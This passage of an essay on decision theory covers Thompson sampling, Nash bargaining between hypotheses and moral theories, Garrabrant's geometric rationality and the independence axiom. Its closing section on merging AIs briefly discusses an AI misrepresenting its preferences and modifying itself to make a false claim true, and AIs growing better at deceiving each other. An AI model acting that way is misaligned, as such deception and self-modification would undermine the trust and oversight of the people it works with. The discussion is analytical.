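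Leike and colleagues give a similar example, in which a safe option always earns slightly less than the maximum, while Thompson sampling searches the other options for the one that earns it. A count of mistakes doesn't reveal the problem, because taking the safe option counts as a mistake every time.

The commenter noted that plurality never passes either, so multiplying isn't the reason Thompson sampling never passes. Garrabrant agreed and said that Thompson sampling makes two changes to the expected-reward rule. It replaces the rewards under each hypothesis with a single favorite action, and it multiplies across hypotheses instead of adding. Plurality makes only the first change, while Nash bargaining between the hypotheses makes only the second. Nash bargaining would pass, since passing earns 9 whatever the combination is. He saw no reason the two changes had to go together, except that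 Thompson sampling has good long-run guarantees.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

But bargaining between hypotheses brings back the problem of zero points. Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses. Action *a* earns 10 under the first and nothing under the second, and *b* does the reverse. Maximizing the product of expected rewards means choosing each action half the time. Now suppose every action earns 10 more under the first hypothesis. The product is now highest when the agent always chooses *b*, even though the difference in reward between *a* and *b* is the same as before under each hypothesis. Thompson sampling still chooses each half the time. Garrabrant sees this as an advantage of reducing rewards to favorite actions. The quantities being multiplied are then the probabilities of taking each hypothesis's favorite action, which have a natural zero when the agent never takes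 it.

Abram Demski proposed a different zero point in *Geometric UDT*. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent uses its initial probabilities to choose a complete plan in advance and doesn't revise it as evidence comes in. Demski worries that such an agent might refuse to learn what people value. In his example, a superintelligent machine thinks it equally likely that humans value puppies or rainbows, and will soon be able to find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling one with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. If only the actual world counts, the best plan is to find out which they value and then make it, for an expected utility of 95.

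A problem arises if the things humans value also count when they are made in the counterfactual world. Making rainbows in both worlds is then worth 200 if humans value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, so its expected utility is 100. Making what humans value in each world still has an expected utility of only 95. The machine therefore makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

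Demski's solution is to bargain between the two hypotheses, with the zero point set at what each would get from an agent that does revise its plans. This rules out the all-rainbows plan, which would give the puppy hypothesis nothing instead of 90. No plan improves on the zero point under one hypothesis without doing worse under the other, so the machine makes whatever humans turn out to value.

A commenter replied that rainbows in both worlds is the right answer, because rainbows are cheaper and neither hypothesis cares which world it gets them in. Demski answered that this would be true if the even odds described what people want, but here they describe uncertainty about what people want. Unlike Garrabrant's agents, Demski's is VNM-rational, because its plan maximizes expected utility for some set of initial probabilities, though not the agent's actual ones. The proposal has a serious flaw,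 which Demski acknowledges. If any two hypotheses value exactly opposite things, a gain for one is always a loss for the other, so no plan has a positive product, and the agent has no reason to prefer even a plan that helps under every other hypothesis.

### Where to stop adding

Garrabrant calls the line between adding and multiplying the "AM-GM boundary", after the arithmetic and geometric means. Thompson sampling adds within each hypothesis, to find the best action under that hypothesis, and multiplies across hypotheses. Nash bargaining adds within each person, to find an expected utility, and multiplies across people. Inside the boundary, the parts may "exploit" each other, by which Garrabrant means that the agent maximizes the total even if some parts get nothing.

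Units that are too large cause the same problems as adding. If all hypotheses are in a single unit, the agent follows the expected-reward rule and never checks for wolves. If all people are in a single unit, one of them can become a utility monster. If units are too small, the agent can't maximize anything. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* gives the example of ten subagents that each care about a different resource, such as dollars, bananas or pearls. If each available action yields only one resource, the agent chooses each action 10% of the time, even if one action yields a thousand pearls and another a single banana.

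The units are also too small in the lock example, where each of a million combinations is a separate party. If a single hypothesis contains all the uncertainty about the combination, the best action under it is to pass until the combination is known, so Thompson sampling passes. But this requires someone to group the hypotheses sensibly beforehand, which is part of the problem the agent is supposed to solve.

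Garrabrant says the right place for the boundary depends on context. He endorses letting his own subagents exploit each other in some cases and not in others, and raises the same question about his family, his country and his species. He suggests it may be wise to keep the units small while we are still exploring, even if we eventually want them to be large.

Two commenters proposed that we add things that are commensurable, meaning they share a unit, and multiply things that aren't. One of them described the units as groups whose members are willing to sacrifice for each other. This rule fits the original argument about people well but fits hypotheses badly, because an agent with one reward function measures reward in the same unit under every hypothesis. Under this rule, the agent would add, which is right for the lock but wrong for the wolves. The commenters disagreed about whether one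 person's different views of the world are commensurable.

### When adding is good enough

Garrabrant also describes situations that favor adding, such as having little time left. Exploration only helps in later rounds, so on the last round the agent in the earlier example should take the action that is 70% likely to be best. Relatedly, Francetich and Kreps (2023) found in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II* that when people discount future rewards, Thompson sampling can do badly compared with methods that weigh the value of learning against the immediate reward lost.

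Garrabrant replies that fairness between possible selves is a reason to make a Kelly bet even once, and that people should be careful about abandoning a practiced strategy at the last moment. The fairness argument seems weak for hypotheses, because at most one of several competing hypotheses is true, while the people who lose out under a policy all exist.

In the other situation, your effect is small compared with the total. Suppose a coin toss wins $150 or loses $100. Someone with only $100 who maximizes the geometric expectation of their wealth will refuse, because losing would leave them with nothing. But if the money belongs to a charitable fund of $1 million, the toss raises the fund's geometric expectation by $24.99, almost exactly the $25 it adds to the ordinary expectation. The logarithm is nearly a straight line over such small changes, so maximizing either expectation leads to the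 same choice.

This stops working when many people make the same choice. If 10,000 donors each stake $100 of the fund on the same toss, they risk all of it. Garrabrant also objects that someone who cares about the total across many places has already decided to add, so the argument partly assumes its conclusion.

### Groups within groups

Ideally, it wouldn't matter where we drew the boundaries between groups, and Garrabrant shows that it doesn't for proportional betting at fair odds. Suppose a second bettor with $100 thinks the coin is 90% likely to land tails and bets $80 on tails. With the first bettor's $20 on heads, the net bet is $60 on tails. Marge has $200 and thinks the two bettors are equally likely to be right, so she gives tails a probability of 65% and also bets $60 on it. If the coin lands heads, the two bettors have $120 and $20, a ratio of six to one. By Bayes' rule, Marge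 should now divide her trust between them in the same ratio. If everyone instead bet everything on the likelier side, the two bettors would cancel out while Marge put $200 on tails.

*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* shows that this doesn't carry over to Nash bargaining in general. Suppose societies B and C each score an option by the geometric mean of their members' gains, compared with what those members would have outside their society. If the scores are *s*ᴮ and *s*ꟲ, all the members bargaining together would maximize *s*ᴮ × *s*ꟲ. But each society already achieves some score without the other, say *z*ᴮ and *z*ꟲ, and when they bargain as societies they count only what they gain beyond that:

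(*s*ᴮ − *z*ᴮ)(*s*ꟲ − *z*ꟲ) = *s*ᴮ*s*ꟲ − *z*ꟲ*s*ᴮ − *z*ᴮ*s*ꟲ + *z*ᴮ*z*ꟲ

The last term is the same for every option, but the middle two can change the choice. For example, suppose each society has two members, and they must choose between projects X and Y without randomizing.

| | No cooperation | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains of B's members | 3 and 3 | 4 and 9 | 4 and 4 |
| Gains of C's members | 1 and 1 | 2 and 8 | 7 and 7 |
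| B's score | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| C's score | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Product of the scores | 3 | 24 | 28 |
| Product of the societies' gains | 0 | 9 | 6 |

The four members bargaining together choose Y, while the two societies choose X, because B does nearly as well alone as it would under Y. The two methods would always agree if both societies' zero points were 0, but that requires each society to have a member who gains nothing from belonging to it. They disagree here because the four members measure their gains from life outside both societies. If they measured from life in two separate societies, the products would be 42 for X and 36 for Y, and they would choose X too.

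## One agent with several values: fairness between its parts and the independence axiom

A single person can also want things that conflict. Garrabrant imagines someone who is two-thirds devoted to saving the world and one-third devoted to playing video games. Because saving the world has the larger share, the person first tries working all the time, but this doesn't last. They then settle on working two-thirds of the time. Eventually they decide to work in the situations where work does the most good and play games in the others.

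### Saving the world or playing video games

Garrabrant's model has five equally likely kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5. An hour of work in world 5 is five times as likely to save the world as an hour in world 1. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of time the person spends working in world *i*. The world-saving part's utility is *S* = *p*₁ + 2*p*₂ + 3*p*₃ + 4*p*₄ + 5*p*₅, and the game-playing part's utility is the remaining time, 5 − (*p*₁ + … + *p*₅). With a weight of 2/3 on the world-saving part and 1/3 on the game-playing part, the product is highest when the five shares are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the person only plays games in the two worlds where work helps least and only works in the other three.

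Garrabrant thinks this treats the wish to play games unfairly, because someone who wants to play a game wants to play it in the world they are in, while someone who wants to save the world may care about every world equally. He replaces the game-playing part with five local ones, each with a weight of 1/15 and a utility of 1 − *p*ᵢ. The best shares are now (*i* − 1)/*i*, or 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5.

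To see why, multiply each 1 − *p*ᵢ by 10*i*, which doesn't affect which plan is best. The score is then the geometric mean of fifteen numbers: ten copies of *S* and the five numbers 10*i*(1 − *p*ᵢ). Those five add up to 150 − 10*S*, so all fifteen add up to 150 and their ordinary average is 10 under any plan. The geometric mean can't exceed the ordinary average, and the two are equal only when all the numbers are the same. Setting each of the five to 10 gives *p*ᵢ = (*i* − 1)/*i*, and *S* is then 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4, which is also 10.

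| Plan | Share of time working in worlds 1 to 5 | *S* | Average time for games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same split everywhere | 2/3 in each | 10 | 33% |
| One game-playing part | 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 40% |
| Five local parts | 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 | 10 | 46% |

The last plan does as much for the world as the fixed split and leaves more time for games. The person in world 5 still has to work 80% of the time, partly for the sake of people in worlds 1 to 4 who will never find out. Garrabrant concedes that one could argue for more games in world 5, because the parts in other worlds aren't present to enforce the deal.

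Splitting one party into five subagents that want the same thing and share its weight doesn't change the result, because multiplying five copies of *x*^(1/15) gives *x*^(1/3). The result changes here because the five want different things. A single game-playing part adds up its hours across worlds, so it will give up every hour in world 5 for enough hours in world 1. With five local parts, a plan that allows no games in some world has a product of zero. The result therefore depends on where we draw the AM-GM boundary, and we have to decide whether a desire is local before doing the calculation.

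The moderate numbers also depend on the example, where the best world is only five times as good as the worst. In a more general model with the same weights, a person never works in a world where effort does less than a third of the average good, and works at least 99% of the time where it does fifty times the average. If the good that people can do varies that widely, most versions of the person will spend almost all their time either working or playing.

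### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply Nash's rule to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory is a party to the bargain, weighted by the person's confidence in it. It's unclear what should happen if the theories fail to agree, so the zero points are again open to dispute. Candidates include the worst option according to each theory, doing nothing, and following one theory chosen by lottery.

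In one of their examples, Jenny has to make two decisions. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism and common-sense morality. Utilitarianism slightly favors killing the one and strongly favors reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality slightly favors helping the homeless and is strongly against killing. If we measure gains from the worst Pareto optimal option for each theory, the gains (utilitarianism first) are:

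| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 20 and 0 | 19 and 19 |
| Help the homeless | 1 and 1 | 0 and 20 |

If Jenny makes the two decisions separately, each is a direct conflict between equally weighted theories, so under Nash's rule she tosses a fair coin both times. Each theory then has an expected gain of 10. If she makes them together, she lets the two die and reduces extinction risk, a combination worth 19 to each theory.

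Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against Nash's rule. Nobody can make all the decisions of a lifetime at once, and any smaller grouping seems arbitrary. Adding up the theories' weighted values avoids the problem, as long as the value of one decision doesn't depend on the other. Defenders of bargaining have replied that a person should treat whatever they can decide together as one decision. This gives the right answer for Jenny, but it doesn't help someone who faces the second decision years after the first and could never trade one for the other.

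Their other main criticism concerns randomizing. Many donors who are unsure whether poverty or animal welfare matters more want to split their money between the two. Nash's rule can recommend a split even when each theory values every dollar equally. But in that case, staking the whole budget on a suitably weighted coin toss is just as good under the rule, and those donors probably don't want to do that. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of adding. When they published the paper in 2024, they considered the question open.

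### Atlanta, Boston or California

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that Nash's rule violates the independence axiom, although they don't consider this an objection in itself. Garrabrant defends the violation. For this purpose he gives a definition of a geometrically rational agent, which he says isn't good enough for general use. Such an agent has a probability distribution over several utility functions, all with values in a fixed interval such as 0 to 1. It prefers lottery *M* to lottery *L* exactly when *M* has the higher value of

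G over *U* of (E over outcomes of *U*).

We first take the ordinary expected utility of the lottery under each utility function, and then take the geometric expectation of the results. A VNM-rational agent is the special case with a single utility function. Kelly bettors are VNM-rational in this sense, because they maximize the expectation of a single function, the logarithm of wealth. The dispute over independence is therefore about Nash bargaining, not about everything Garrabrant calls geometric.

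His example is a married couple choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob may also get a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city, while Alice likes California about as much as Boston. They would certainly go if he got the offer, and they think this is 80% likely. Garrabrant doesn't give utilities, but these fit his description:

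| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Boston | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| California | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 1.6 | 16.2 | 25.92 |
| 80% California, otherwise Boston | 1 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| 40% Atlanta, 60% Boston | 2.2 | 5.8 | 12.76 |

Between Atlanta and Boston alone, the couple chooses Boston. If they have an 80% chance of California, they choose Atlanta as the fallback, because Bob already does very well in expectation and fairness now favors Alice. Mixing the same chance of California into both options reverses their preference, which the independence axiom forbids. In the last row, the couple prefers a lottery between Atlanta and Boston to either city, which also violates the axiom.

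Economists had discussed this kind of preference long before. Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets something indivisible can be better than giving it to either of them outright. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, imagined a mother who has one treat for two children and prefers tossing a coin to choosing between them. The child who loses argues that, by the same preference, the mother should toss again. The mother refuses because that child has already had a chance.

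### Paying a penny to switch

The usual argument for independence is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Suppose Alice and Bob have chosen Atlanta as their fallback and then learn that Bob didn't get the job. Somebody offers to let them switch to Boston for a penny. If they compare the two cities from scratch, Boston wins by 9 to 4 and they pay. They have paid for a plan that they could have had for free and had ranked below their original one.

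Garrabrant answers that they would refuse. They are updateless, so they keep to the plan that was best before they learned about the job. That plan gave Bob an 80% chance of California in exchange for Atlanta otherwise. Machina's mother reasons in a similar way, and the group that keeps tossing a coin for a prize and never hands it over could too.

This reply lets something that might have happened, but didn't, affect where Alice and Bob live, which many people find strange. Hammond argued in 1988 that agents must maximize expected utility if they carry out their own plans and ignore such past possibilities when deciding what to do next. Garrabrant's couple carries out its plans but doesn't maximize expected utility, so it can't ignore those possibilities.

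Philosophers have raised a related problem for ex ante prioritarianism, the view that we should give priority to people whose expected welfare is low. Maximizing the product of expected utilities is a version of this view if the utilities measure welfare. Suppose a fair coin picks either Alice or Bob, and we can then either give each of them 10 or give 14 to the person picked and 7 to the other. After the toss, equal shares have the higher product, 100 rather than 98. But before the toss, each person's expectation is 10 if we will choose equal shares and 10.5 if we will choose unequal shares. Maximizing the product again after the toss therefore leaves both with worse prospects than they could have had.

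Sticking to the better plan avoids this, but then we need to know when the plan should have been made. Suppose that a year earlier, Alice and Bob had thought an offer from California only 5% likely and had to name a single fallback. Boston would have scored 9.55 and Atlanta 7.51. By last week, with the chance at 80%, Atlanta was the better fallback. Now that there is no offer, the two plans conflict. Dating the plan from the beginning of time would give everyone the same starting point, but it's doubtful that people who might never have existed had any expected welfare then.

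An agreement the couple actually made last week has a date, and they have good reason to keep it. But Garrabrant also wants them to follow agreements they would have made if they had thought about it. In his example, they are already set on California when the offer disappears, and they move to Atlanta because they would have chosen it as the fallback. His defense is much weaker for hypothetical agreements like this one, because they could date from any moment.

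### Other ways to explain the couple's choice

One commenter argued that the couple should buy insurance instead. If California falls through, they could move to Boston and Bob could compensate Alice. Alice loses 3 and Bob gains 8 when they switch from Atlanta to Boston, so both would be better off if he could make up her loss by giving up less than 8. Garrabrant agrees that people who can freely transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum at that rate. He chose a decision this big because it isn't obvious that Bob could compensate Alice for it.

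Another commenter proposed including the job offer in the description of the outcomes. "Atlanta after no offer" and "Atlanta after an offer" would then be different outcomes with different utilities, and the couple could satisfy the axiom. But the outcomes would also have to record how likely the offer had been. With a 5% chance of an offer the best single fallback is Boston, and with an 80% chance it's Atlanta, though in both cases no offer came. The axiom would then hardly restrict what the couple can choose, because changing the chances in a lottery would also change its outcomes.

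A third objection is that a couple doesn't have preferences, only a rule for making decisions. Garrabrant had anticipated this in his answer about insurance, where he asked why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. A commenter replied that a rule can have many practical virtues without being evidence about rationality, and cited Harsanyi's theorem to argue that only a weighted sum counts as a group's preference. But this doesn't settle the question about Bob, who also has conflicting desires, like the person who wants to save the world and play video games. Garrabrant's question is a fair challenge, although it could equally be a reason to doubt that a conflicted person's choices reveal a single set of preferences.

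### When two AIs merge

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, reached a similar conclusion about artificial agents. In his example, one AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe to become paperclips and another wants at least 60% to become staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if it succeeds and 0 otherwise. They can't both succeed, but both could fail, for example by fighting a destructive war. So they consider building a single AI to replace them both.

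If the new AI maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, it will pursue whichever goal scores higher, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the other goal will foresee this and refuse to merge. Both might accept a fair lottery between the two goals, but a VNM-rational agent never prefers a lottery to each of its possible results. Wei Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only into an "irrational" one. A commenter suggested avoiding this by tossing a coin that both trust and then building an AI with only the winner's goal.

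More generally, if two agents can randomize and their merger is Pareto optimal, the merged agent maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. They need to toss a coin only where the frontier of possible deals is flat, so that several deals tie for the highest weighted sum.

The same reasoning applies to Alice and Bob. Suppose they give her utilities a weight of 4 and his a weight of 1. California then scores 24, Atlanta 17 and Boston 13. An agent that maximizes the weighted sum goes to California if it can and to Atlanta otherwise. It also refuses to pay a penny for Boston, without considering what might have been. It is VNM-rational, so it would choose Atlanta over Boston even if California had never been possible.

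Much of what Garrabrant wants is therefore compatible with the independence axiom, provided that the parties bargain once and then keep their weights. Multiplying still matters for choosing the weights, which depend on the opportunities that the parties expect. Coin tosses are harder to reconcile with the axiom. Under the full Nash solution, the couple would turn down California for Atlanta one time in five, which raises the product from 25.92 to about 27.4. With weights of 19 and 3, California and Atlanta tie at 79, so an agent with these weights is indifferent between the lottery and either city. If one city became even slightly better, the agent would always choose it.

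Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, takes this fragility as a sign that maximizing one utility function is the wrong model of a merged agent. His posts from 2024 and 2025 develop "coalitional agency", the idea that an agent consists of subagents that both cooperate and compete. A weighted sum can't reliably split a cake between two parties who value every slice equally, just as it couldn't split Alice and Bob's $100. Ngo suggests that subagents bargain over decision-making procedures, since they can't foresee every decision they will face. His model is the cake-sharing rule in which one person cuts and the other chooses, because each does best by following it. He suggests prediction markets for combining beliefs, auctions for choosing actions and votes for settling values, though he calls the work vague and tentative.

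The commenter who raised the point about Pareto optimal mergers saw no reason for anyone to accept a procedure that leaves both sides worse off than they could be. Ngo answered that the best mergers often require more trust than the parties have. If a married couple divides up its decisions, some of those decisions will clash. One spouse could avoid this by making all the decisions and giving full weight to the other's interests, but would then have little incentive to keep giving them that weight. People therefore keep some power for themselves, even when this is inefficient.

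AIs might solve this problem better than spouses can. Wei Dai described a method in which two AIs jointly supervise the construction of a successor, check that it runs the code they agreed on, and hand over their resources to it. Ngo replied that this only helps if the code contains an explicit utility function, which a neural network doesn't. An AI could also gain by misrepresenting what it wants. For example, it might claim that it gets very angry without cake, and then modify itself to make this true. Wei Dai answered that a superintelligent AI could probably work out what the other really wants from historical records and simulations. Ngo doubted this, because AIs that are better at detecting deception will face others that are better at deceiving. A commenter suggested that AIs might develop ways to reveal their inner workings to each other, which would make such lies pointless.

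These are reasons why separate agents might avoid merging, but whether fairness justifies violating independence is a separate question. They also apply less to the parts of one person. As another commenter noted, the parts of an organism survive or die together, so evolution strongly favors cooperation between them. The person choosing between work and video games may still have trouble keeping a bargain, but neither desire can leave with the resources.
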